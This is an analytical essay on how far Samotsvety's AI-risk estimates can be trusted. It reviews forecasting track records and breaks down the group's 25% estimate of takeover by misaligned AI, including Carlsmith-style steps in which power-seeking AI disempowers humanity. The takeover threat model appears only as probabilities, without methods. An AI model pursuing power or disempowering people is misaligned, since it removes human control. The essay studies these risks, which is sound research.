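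Good forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but if they have already taken all the available evidence into account, their next revision should be about as likely to go one way as the other. Most of Lifland's large revisions since 2022 have moved his dates for advanced AI earlier, which suggests that he was repeatedly too slow to believe in fast progress. None of the dates in the table has been tested yet, and the latest ones could be an overreaction.

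### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate the chance of catastrophe too. But Lifland wrote in 2022 that his earlier dates should raise his probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 "a bit", and guessed that he would settle between 20% and 60%.

One argument for the link is that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that AI companies were not on track to align an AI system able to replace their researchers, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend. If such a system arrives in 2027 instead of 2035, there are eight fewer years to solve that problem or agree on a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues also expected China to be able to steal the method for training it. If the forecasters are right, faster progress makes AI more dangerous as well as bringing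 the danger forward.

A simpler argument is that AI cannot take over before it is powerful enough to do so. Anyone who thought such AI might not exist by a certain date must have lowered their probability of catastrophe by that date to account for this, and should raise it when they learn that AI is progressing faster than they expected.

The size of that effect depends on the date. If someone in 2022 thought there was a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, roughly Lifland's view before the MATH result, and a 25% chance of takeover, that implies a 37.5% risk of takeover if such AI arrives. Becoming certain that it will arrive raises the total from 25% to 37.5%, and further benchmark progress can't raise it more through timing alone. The effect can be larger for nearer dates. If someone gives a 40% chance of such AI by 2050 and a 5% risk if it arrives, the total is 2%. Raising the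 chance of arrival to 90% more than doubles the total, to 4.5%.

The second example is close to what experts have said. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they estimated a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by mid-century. Those figures may well be too low if the experts expected AI to progress too slowly, but faster progress alone cannot raise the estimate from 2% to 25%. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how AI systems will behave and whether people can stop them, and no benchmark question has tested those beliefs.

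AI experts also forecast capabilities better than superforecasters did, yet the experts still give catastrophe a low probability. Evidently, forecasting AI progress more accurately does not always lead to a high estimate.

Another reason for caution, from Todd's review, is that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though its abilities grew much faster than they had predicted. If businesses are slow to adopt AI, a catastrophe that depends on AI running large parts of the economy may also come later than the benchmarks suggest.

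But that comparison is weaker for the kind of takeover Lifland fears. He and his colleagues expect AI to automate research inside AI companies first. This could have little effect on GDP, so an economist watching national statistics might see nothing unusual until very late.

Forecasters could measure the link directly by giving one probability of catastrophe if progress is fast and another if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects such pairs from AI models, which estimate how each risk changes if capabilities advance faster or slower than expected. Answers from Samotsvety's members would show how much their takeover estimate depends on when they expect powerful AI to arrive, and therefore how much the surprises since 2022 should have changed it.

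## Records of comparable teams

Readers trust several other forecasting teams for the same reason they trust Samotsvety, but outsiders can check much more of some teams' records than of others'. Good Judgment's superforecasters have the best-documented record, because a government agency set the questions and compared several teams' answers.

### Good Judgment's superforecasters

IARPA's tournament lasted four years. One dataset from it contains 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. The questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. According to Kokotajlo, the organisers kept only questions where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. They scored forecasts on the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2.

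The Good Judgment Project pooled its volunteers' answers and then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. This step, called extremising, corrects for the excess caution that averaging tends to produce. The pooled forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The 60% figure seems to mean a Brier score 60% lower. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment executives, put the lead over the four rival teams at 35% to 72%.

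Those margins are for the whole project. For the superforecasters alone, Kokotajlo quotes a series of comparisons by Philip Tetlock, the project's co-leader. Teams of ordinary volunteers beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets (where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities) beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these figures can be multiplied together, the superforecaster teams' error was between 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.61 and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50 of the crowd's, or 39% to 50% smaller.

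The tournament was also large enough to test whether skill lasts. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65. Three founders and two seasons are too few for a similar calculation for Samotsvety.

The organisers left out questions with an obvious answer, which excluded almost every rare event, so four years of results contain very little evidence on whether superforecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But Kokotajlo reports that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

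### Small groups of good forecasters

Samotsvety's published estimates pool the views of a few people, eight for the first nuclear forecast and eleven for AI takeover, so it matters whether a small, selected group can forecast more accurately than a large crowd.

Scott Alexander tested this in a contest whose results he published on Astral Codex Ten (2023). He and two amateur statisticians asked 508 people for probabilities on 71 possible events in 2022, with at most five minutes of research per question. The average of all 508 people's forecasts and the median superforecaster each did better than 84% of the individual entrants. The average of the 12 participating superforecasters' forecasts did better than 97%.

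Prediction markets did even better, beating all but two of the entrants, though traders had unlimited time for research. The contest also covered only one year, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected the answers to several questions at once.

The contest is also a reason to trust group results more than an individual's win. Its winner, a data scientist at Amazon, said he had deliberately made his forecasts bolder than his actual beliefs on questions that an invasion would affect, because last place was no worse than second. He thought he would have done much worse than average if Russia had not invaded.

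### The claim that they beat intelligence analysts by 30%

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. It became public in November 2013, when Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had beaten the average analyst by about that much.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) is the fullest check of the claim. "technicalities" is Gavin Leech's username, Misha Yagudin is one of Samotsvety's founders, and Arb is a research consultancy. They found that people who repeated the claim usually relied on a study by Seth Goldstein and his colleagues. Goldstein managed the tournament for IARPA.

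Goldstein's team used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Intelligence analysts had answered them on a classified prediction market, and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers had answered them separately. The analysts' market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, so the project was 34.7% more accurate. That margin is large, but it is between the analysts' market and the project's best method, not between analysts and superforecasters.

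The winning method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better past accuracy, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Nobody scored the superforecasters separately. The review originally credited them with the win, and a reader named Tim Oliver pointed out the mistake in a comment. Yagudin resisted at first, with some justification, because a 2017 paper by the project's own researchers had also described the result as a win for superforecasters. Good Judgment then confirmed that Oliver was right, and Yagudin and Leech corrected the text.

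The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts traded on a market with few participants, while an algorithm pooled the volunteers' forecasts. When some of the project's volunteers traded on a market of their own, they did only about as well as the analysts. Technicalities and colleagues therefore conclude that the algorithm accounts for part of the 34.7%. Yagudin expects the algorithm would have improved the analysts' results considerably, but nobody has tried it on their forecasts.

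Goldstein's team picked the project's most accurate algorithm from about twenty after seeing the results. This probably made little difference, since several others came within 2% of it. The scoring rule is a bigger problem because it rewards people for exaggerating the chance that an event will happen soon, a flaw that Sempere and Lawsen later described. Unlike the traders on both markets, the volunteers in the pool had earned their own scores under that rule and could have learned to exploit it.

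Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting for government, added that the analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament covered many subjects, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. In that case, the study compared two groups of generalists, one with access to secret information. Ruhl suspects that this access may even have made the analysts' forecasts worse, since experiments have found that people give secret information too much weight.

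Ignatius cannot have taken his 30% from the finished study, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his article appeared. Ruhl says that someone leaked early tournament results to Ignatius, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that those results came from the previous year.

The two executives admit that Good Judgment's own website had added to the confusion and that no direct comparison exists, but they offer an indirect one. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and Good Judgment found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and the pooling algorithm. The algorithm had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before, which suggests that the superforecasters' market would have beaten them too. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from different years and questions, and finding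 no significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good.

The project's best pooled forecast was still about a third more accurate than an internal prediction market of analysts. That is a remarkable result for volunteers who received a $150 gift card for a year's work and had no security clearances.

### Forecasters against experts

In its review, Arb also looked for other evidence that skilled forecasters beat specialists, and found surprisingly little. Yagudin and Leech were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. In the best study they found comparing forecasters with experts, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a pooled crowd of forecasters with a pooled crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%.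 Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks.

Yagudin had interests on both sides. He benefits as a generalist forecaster if people believe that generalists beat experts, but Samotsvety competes for attention with Good Judgment, whose most famous claim the review weakened. The review mentions in a footnote that his team on Foretell had a relative Brier score four times better than the "top forecaster" team, apparently the platform's paid Pros. By that September the Pros' score had slipped to slightly worse than zero, so the ratio was no longer meaningful. But the review's arguments rest on published data that others have checked, and Good Judgment accepted the main correction.

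In the passage most relevant to Samotsvety, the reviewers argued that forecasting what AI systems will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work, so it might be better to look beyond generalists to machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting. They gave this only 40% confidence, but one of Samotsvety's founders co-wrote the review, six months before the team published its takeover estimate.

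### Metaculus Pro Forecasters

Metaculus pays people who did well in its earlier tournaments to forecast on new questions. Since 2024, it has used teams of these Pro Forecasters as a human benchmark for AI, giving them the same questions as the best bots. Because Metaculus chooses the Pros before they make these forecasts, good luck in the earlier tournaments cannot inflate their later scores.

The Pros led the bots by 11.3 points on the site's scale in the third quarter of 2024, and by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in the next three quarters. All of these leads were statistically significant except the 8.9-point one. By summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

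In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025), an outside researcher, tested 12 AI models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 and compared their accuracy with the Pros'. The Pros had answered 157 of the 334 questions in the main set and 41 of the 130 in a second set, which Lu used to guard against models seeing later news. The best models were significantly less accurate than the Pros.

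Lu's comparison with ordinary forecasters is less direct. The best model's Brier score was 0.135 on the 0 to 1 scale, which falls between the scores of 0.149 and 0.121 that other researchers had measured for human crowds on different questions. Those questions may have been easier or harder, so we can't tell from these scores whether the model beat the crowd.

These results show that the Pros forecast much better than the AI systems of 2024 and early 2025. They do not show how the Pros compare with Good Judgment's superforecasters, although Lu calls the Pros "superforecasters" too. The questions were also very short-term, with an average of 38 days between forecast and outcome in Lu's data.

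### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs mainly to measure progress in AI, ranks superforecasters, members of the public and AI systems on one leaderboard. About half of its yes-or-no questions come from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures from the first half of 2026 give superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on the 0 to 1 scale. The two best AI systems, one from CassiAI and one from xAI, each scored 0.103, so the superforecasters' error was about 17% smaller. Members of the public did much worse, and their median forecaster had already fallen to 22nd on the leaderboard by October 2025.

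The institute now presents these results on a scale that is easier to read, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always saying 50% scores 50%. Superforecasters score 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. Someone who gave a 70.6% chance to everything that happened and a 29.4% chance to everything that did not would also score 70.6%. The score is not the percentage of questions that superforecasters got right.

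On a single question, the index can reward exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely should expect an index of 58% if they report 70%, but 70% if they report 100%. A reader was therefore partly right to doubt the institute's statement that the index, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts. Over hundreds of questions, though, the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears, so it hardly affects the leaderboard.

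The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, which lets it compare forecasters who answered different questions. The adjusted scores can change over time. The superforecasters' score was 0.081 in October 2025, so within months it had changed by almost a third of their lead over the best AI systems.

The institute isn't a complete outsider either, since Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, is part of it. But the answers to the questions come from public data and other people's websites, and the institute publishes the underlying scores, so anyone could detect a bias towards superforecasters.

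Their lead over AI systems may be gone by now. A linear extrapolation of past results predicted that AI systems would catch up around May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The summer's near-tie on Metaculus suggests that the earlier part of that range was realistic.

### The Swift Centre

The Swift Centre is a London nonprofit that makes forecasts for clients, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a British government department. Michael Story, a superforecaster and former managing director of Good Judgment, founded it in 2022. It specialises in conditional questions, such as whether an oil company would stop production in Venezuela if the United States took military action there.

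Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre*, a partly machine-written reference page, reports the centre's published average Brier score of 0.115 on the 13 public forecasts that came due in 2025, apparently on the 0 to 1 scale. The centre was right that India and Pakistan would not fight a major war and that bird flu would not become a pandemic. It misjudged the market for liquefied natural gas after an unexpected fall in Chinese imports, and admitted this in its review.

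Longterm Wiki calls the centre's score excellent but doesn't mention any other forecasters who answered the same questions, and the score means little without that comparison. Suppose that most of the 13 events were as unlikely as a pandemic. Someone who gave each event a 10% chance, without doing any research, would score 0.072 if one of them happened and 0.133 if two did. The centre's score of 0.115 is between those two.

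Thirteen questions would be too few even with a comparison group. Lu cites a simulation of 50-question tournaments in which a forecaster with a lot of random error beat a perfect one 24% of the time. The centre's work for clients may be much more extensive, but outsiders cannot see how accurate it was.

### Sentinel

Sentinel does not appear to have published any scores for its forecasts. Such scores would be especially useful for judging Samotsvety, because Sempere founded Sentinel and Sentinel describes its foresight team as top forecasters from Samotsvety.

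An outsider could score the team's forecasts, because its newsletter gives precise questions, deadlines and pooled probabilities. In April, *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (Sempere, 2026) gave a 41% chance that the Democrats would take the Senate in November, a 55% chance of more than a month of free shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by 3 November, and a 20% chance that the United States and Iran would still be fighting on that date. All three deadlines have passed, so these forecasts could now be scored against prediction market prices from the same week. A few dozen more like them would make a useful record.

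Such a record would cover only the group's pooled forecasts, because the newsletter gives the highest and lowest individual answers without names. Those answers can be far apart, as on the Senate question, where they ranged from 10% to 63%.

Some of the forecasts can never be fully tested because they depend on alternative conditions, only one of which can come true. For example, the team's pooled forecast gave a 2% chance of a US civil war by 2030 if enough states agree to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, and 1.6% if they do not. One forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%, a much larger effect than in the pooled forecast.

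### How well outsiders can check each record

The table starts with the best verified record and ends with the least verified. The order says nothing about which team is most accurate.

| Team | Who scored the forecasts | Compared with | Questions | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 2011–2015 | IARPA | Control group and four rival teams | About 500 | Public forecast data |
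| Superforecasters since 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute and Alexander | AI systems, the public and contest entrants | 71 in Alexander's contest | Public datasets |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | Metaculus, and Lu for some questions | AI systems | 198 in Lu's data | Published methods and results |
| Samotsvety's founders, 2020–2021 | Foretell | Other users and teams | 15 to 36 known per founder each season | Individual places, but no longer the team scores |
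| Swift Centre, 2025 | The centre itself | Nobody | 13 | The centre's own review |
| Sentinel | Nobody | Nobody | None scored | The forecasts themselves |

The track record of Samotsvety's founders is stronger evidence than the Swift Centre's because a platform scored the founders' forecasts, while the Swift Centre scored its own. But the founders answered far fewer questions than the Good Judgment Project's forecasters.

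Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Samotsvety and superforecasters on the same questions. The closest evidence is the founders' win over Foretell's paid Pros. Some of those Pros may have been superforecasters, but no separate score for those who were seems to be public. On Good Judgment Open, Samotsvety compare their members only with the median user. Half of the group's current members are superforecasters, so a fair comparison would probably have to use the three founders, who are not.

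The test would also need about 150 independent questions for a true gap of 0.02 on the 0 to 2 scale to reach two standard errors, if the difference between the two teams' scores varied from question to question as much as Lifland's scores did in 2021. That gap is about half of the founders' average advantage over Foretell's median participant. The simplest way to run the test would be for the founders to answer a few rounds of ForecastBench questions alongside a new group of superforecasters.

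## Who made the AI catastrophe estimates and how

Eleven forecasters contributed to Samotsvety's 25% estimate for AI takeover, and eight of them were not on the winning team. Testing the three founders against superforecasters would therefore still leave out most of the people who made Samotsvety's AI estimates.

### The September 2022 survey

Lifland collected the forecasts after two requests. He had mentioned the group's views on AI risk in a book review, and a reader asked for the numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, wanted forecasts on three questions. Lifland put five questions to members, including the foundation's three, and published the results in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*.

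| Question | All eleven | Five who were not highly engaged effective altruists before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

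The FTX Foundation defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would.

The first two questions are conditional. The takeover question excludes futures in which another catastrophe comes before "APS" AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses that term, in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for systems that outperform people at tasks important for gaining power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to overpower humans. If the chance of an earlier catastrophe were 10%, the 25% estimate would imply a 22.5% overall probability of takeover. The newsletter *Future Matters* reported the 25% without this condition.

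The 38% estimate is higher because it assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including those caused by people misusing it. The two figures are roughly consistent. If the eleven forecasters had given AGI about a 60% chance of arriving by 2070, which is between their answers for 2042 and 2100, the chance of AGI arriving by then and leading to catastrophe would be 0.6 × 38%, or about 23%.

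Lifland did not publish reasons for the individual forecasts, because members did not have time to write them up, and he did not say who gave which number. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the forecasters who gave 3% and 91.5% disagreed about the technology, the politics or the meaning of "takeover".

### What the averaging hides

Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest, as the team did with its nuclear forecasts a month later. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333. The geometric mean *G* of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product, and the combined probability is *G*/(1 + *G*).

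The individual answers from 2022 are not public, but some from a later exercise are. Samotsvety (2024) asked seven forecasters for the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The AI section lists six answers: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. As odds, these are 0.010, 0.020, 0.111, 0.190, 0.538 and 0.667. The sixth root of their product is 0.108, which is equivalent to a probability of 9.7%. The table compares this result with other ways of combining the six answers, and shows the effect of changing the lowest answer from 1% to 0.1%.

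| Method | Actual answers | With 0.1% instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Median | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, all six (the published method) | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without highest and lowest | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The six forecasters behind the "about 10%" estimate disagreed widely. Two thought such a disaster very unlikely, and two thought it had more than a one in three chance. The method for combining their forecasts gives a lot of influence to those near zero. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% divides the odds by about ten, as does lowering one from 53% to 10%. Trimming protects against a single extreme forecast of this kind, so Lifland had good reason to use it.

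Individual forecasters were unsure of their own numbers too. One wrote that they went back and forth between 0.2% and 20%, and was probably the one who settled on either 1% or 2%. If that forecaster had answered 0.2%, the published figure would have been 7% or 8%, while an answer of 20% would have raised it to between 14% and 16%.

Trimming made little difference to the 25% from 2022. If 3% and 91.5% were the two forecasts that Lifland dropped, putting them back raises the aggregate to only about 27%, because they roughly cancel out. The two are still far apart, since the odds implied by 91.5% are almost 350 times those implied by 3%. When readers asked about the wide ranges, Lifland replied that they were common on such hard questions, and that narrow ranges would have made him worry that members were copying each other. He added that on a few questions most forecasts were fairly close together,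 with one or two outliers at each end.

### Effective altruists and the rest

The effective altruism movement has treated AI as a major threat for years, so its members might give high estimates for social reasons. To reduce this concern, Lifland calculated the separate figures for the five forecasters less involved in the movement. His description suggests that he dropped the highest and lowest answers here too, in which case the 14% comes from just three people. The other six forecasters must have averaged roughly 40%, give or take about ten percentage points because of the dropped answers.

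The two groups disagreed much more about how dangerous AI would be than about whether it would arrive. The five gave transformative AI a slightly higher chance of arriving by 2100 than the whole group did. If transformative AI and APS AI are treated as the same thing, dividing the chance of takeover by the chance of arrival gives the risk of takeover if the AI arrives, which is 31% for all eleven forecasters and 16% for the five.

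This could mean that the effective altruists had absorbed their movement's assumptions, or that they had thought about the arguments for longer. The survey can't show which. The five also weren't complete outsiders, since one already shared the movement's aims and several became more involved in it after joining Samotsvety.

### How one forecaster reached 35%

Of the eleven forecasts, Lifland could point readers to the reasoning behind only his own forecast of takeover, which he had explained about a week earlier under his username. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022), he argued that the philosopher William MacAskill's 3% estimate of the risk of AI takeover this century was too low. He used the six steps from Carlsmith's report, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

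| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS AI becomes possible and affordable by 2100 | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 85% |
| Systems that do not seek power are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| AI permanently disempowers humanity | 80% |
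| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 35%. Carlsmith had used the same steps for the period to 2070 and got 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Of the report's reviewers, Lifland found Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo the most persuasive. Soares put the risk by 2070 above 77%, and Kokotajlo put it at 65%.

The third and fifth steps leave the most room for disagreement. Lifland thought the third likely because controlling an agent much more capable than oneself seemed very hard, and he saw little hope in existing methods. On the fifth, he thought that only AI within a narrow range of abilities could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to disempower everyone, though he allowed some chance that an early disaster would alert people to the danger in time. Someone who gives each of those two steps 40% and accepts the rest of the table gets 9%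 in total.

Lifland said that his estimate could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought and discussion, a range nearly as wide as the one across all eleven forecasters.

### The eleven and the winning team

Nine forecasts remained after trimming, each with equal weight, so the three founders' forecasts make up at most a third of the weight in the 25% estimate. The rest comes from people whose records are mostly on other platforms.

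The table extends the founders' Good Judgment Open ratios to all the contributors, using the scores that Samotsvety list.

| Contributor | Ratio to median | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Mann | 0.63 | Superforecaster who works in finance |
| Tolga Bilge | 0.65 | Superforecaster and mathematics student |
| Misha Yagudin (founder) | 0.67 | Runs the consultancy Arb |
| Nuño Sempere (founder) | 0.71 | Second on Foretell in 2021 |
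| Jared Leibowich | 0.73 | Superforecaster, first of 7,000 in a 2021 contest on the news |
| Eli Lifland (founder) | 0.76 | First in a Metaculus tournament on vaccines |
| Greg Justice | 0.76 | First in a Good Judgment Open contest |
| Juan Cambeiro | 0.79 | Superforecaster, first in an IARPA tournament on COVID-19 |
| Molly Hickman | None listed | Fourth on Foretell in 2021 |
| Pablo Stafforini | None listed | Philosopher who won two forecasting tournaments |
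| Alex Lyzhov | None listed | Machine learning PhD student who mainly forecasts AI |

Five of the later members have a ratio, and their average is 0.71, the same as the three founders' average. On this measure the newcomers were about as good as the people who won on Foretell, so their absence from those wins matters less. But the members answered different questions, and the median they were measured against ranged from 0.246 to 0.317. Most of these profiles date from May 2023, so some of the results may be more recent than the survey.

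The choice of questions also inflates at least one of the ratios. Lifland wrote in 2022 that his advantage on Good Judgment Open, where his score covers 139 questions, was "a bit inflated" because he sometimes picked questions on which the crowd seemed very wrong, after tips from other forecasters. If other members shared such tips, their ratios are inflated too and are weaker evidence that each of them forecasts well alone.

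Lyzhov, the contributor who specialises in AI, lists no scores and says only that he is active on Metaculus. This doesn't mean that he forecasts badly, but outsiders can't use the page to check his record, which would be the most relevant to the survey's subject.

### How members joined and what they read

The founders mostly invited people with very strong scores who also left sensible comments. Most came from Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus. Lifland said the group applied no ideological test, but he acknowledged that some strong forecasters had joined through social connections, which made the group lean more towards effective altruism.

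Choosing forecasters partly for their comments carries a similar risk, even if nobody intends it. A scoring rule applies equally to everyone, but people tend to find a comment sensible when its reasoning resembles their own. Choosing forecasters for their scores on elections and epidemics also doesn't prevent them from sharing a mistake about AI.

Most of the forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, though some who were short of time may have skimmed it or watched a presentation instead. The group discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, spent part of his last year as an undergraduate researching how to make AI systems resistant to deliberate attempts to fool them. He then worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

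This was more preparation than most people do for a forecasting question. It also means the eleven answers were not independent, since most members had learned the subject from the same document and discussed it with each other. Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism" in those meetings, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. That is some evidence that the case for this risk persuades good forecasters who examine it, though it would be better evidence if they had spent as long on a report arguing the opposite.

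### Sempere's doubts

Sempere himself later made a similar objection. He said he was uneasy about high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and put his own at about 10%. He estimated a chance of about 40% that power-seeking AI of the kind Carlsmith described would be possible and affordable to build by 2070.

Sempere mainly argued that people hear a stronger case for AI being dangerous than against it, because a small and intelligent community had spent years building the case for danger and no community had put the same effort into the opposing case. Someone who hears about AI risk and finds it absurd usually moves on to something else. In a discussion that Sempere quoted, one Samotsvety member compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders often seem to have the better arguments whether or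 not they are right. Other members offered counterarguments, which Sempere did not reproduce.

He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from vague concepts. Many of the arguments he had first learned were about an AI that calculated perfectly and pursued a single goal, and he was unsure which of them applied to modern systems trained on data. He accepted that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but doubted that he could infer much from this about particular systems in the next few decades.

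Sempere suggested that the group separately forecast whether its model was sound. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a 25% risk, that there is a 60% chance its concepts are good enough to rely on, and that the risk is 5% if they are not. The overall estimate is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%, or 17%. Doubt about an argument can therefore lower a forecast even if no step of the argument has been refuted. It can also raise the forecast, if the forecaster thinks the risk is higher when the model is wrong than the model's own estimate.

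Some of his doubts were personal. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people and thought that isolating participants from their normal lives had made them too receptive to strange ideas. He acknowledged that he was partly reacting to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held, and that his distrust might stop him from learning from good arguments. A critic replied that people had now had time to search hard for arguments on both sides, so they were less likely than before to have missed an important one.

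He was criticizing estimates of 70% or more, so his criticism does not contradict the team's 25%. It does apply to the team's highest estimate, 91.5%, which at least one of his colleagues gave.

### The 2023 forecasts of AGI

In January 2023 the research group Epoch asked Samotsvety for new dates for the arrival of AGI. Samotsvety (2023) published eight individual forecasts, from much the same people as in the 2022 survey. This time AGI meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it apart from a well-informed human who can consult experts.

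| AGI by | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 20% to 40% |
| 2050 | 63% | 44% to 75% |
| 2100 | 81% | 67% to 93% |

The estimates for the near future rose a lot, though the team described its earlier figures as "a bit lower". In September 2022 the aggregate probability of AGI by late 2042 was 32%. Four months later the probability by 2030 was almost the same, and six of the eight forecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2039. The new definition probably explains part of the change, because a machine could pass for a person in conversation before it transformed the economy. Samotsvety also attributed the change to more time to think, experience with the latest AI systems, and new investment in the field. The forecasters had discussed how much to worry about one-sided arguments, the problem that troubled Sempere, and still ended up with earlier dates.

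The intervals published with these forecasts show only how much the eight people differed, and leave out each person's own uncertainty. For the year by which AGI would be 90% likely, the 95% interval runs from 2008, 15 years before the forecast was made, to 2320. The average for the same question, 2164, leaves out two people who did not expect the probability ever to reach 90%, partly because another catastrophe might come first.

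The team warned that its record came mostly from questions that closed within 12 months and that members who found AI important might have been more likely to take part. The update gave no new probability of takeover.

### The 2024 estimate of mass deaths

The October 2024 figure of about 10% is often the easiest to compare with other dangers, because the same exercise covered many of them. The forecasters gave war a 23% chance of killing more than a million people in one of the next ten years, and a natural pandemic 22%. The AI figure was well below both, but far above those for climate change (2.5%) and biological weapons (2.2%).

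These categories overlap. A war fought with a pathogen designed by AI would count under war, biological weapons and AI. The forecasters did not all interpret this overlap the same way. One, who explicitly included wars fought with AI, gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it did not. That comes to 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%, the highest answer in the group. Another forecaster was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the category.

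The 10% estimate can't be read as an update of the 25% estimate. It covers a decade instead of most of a century, and its condition is much easier to meet than takeover, since a million people could die through misuse or war while humans stayed in control. Also, only four of the seven forecasters (Lifland, Sempere, Mann and Bilge) had answered the 2022 survey.

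## Deciding how much weight the record supports

A reader who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, and then learns that Samotsvety put it at 25%, has to decide how much to raise their own estimate. Knowing who made the 25% estimate and how well they forecast other things doesn't settle this. People who have thought hard about the question disagree, and some would not raise theirs at all.

### The case for substantial weight

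Forecasting skill is measurable, lasts from year to year and seems to carry over between topics. The LessWrong post *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* suggests this might be a reason to expect good short-range forecasters to be good at long range too. Someone who gives a track record no weight must believe that the skill disappears completely somewhere between one-year and eighty-year forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) object to that kind of certainty in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and add that people who think in absolutes tend to forecast badly.

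Other ways of choosing whom to trust are not obviously better. Many people would turn to AI researchers, who know the subject but have no special skill at putting probabilities on events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed them and found signs that they were not accurate forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that AI models mostly drafted under human direction, gives an example from the survey. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Businesses need time to adopt new technology, but 69 years seems too long for that to explain the whole gap.

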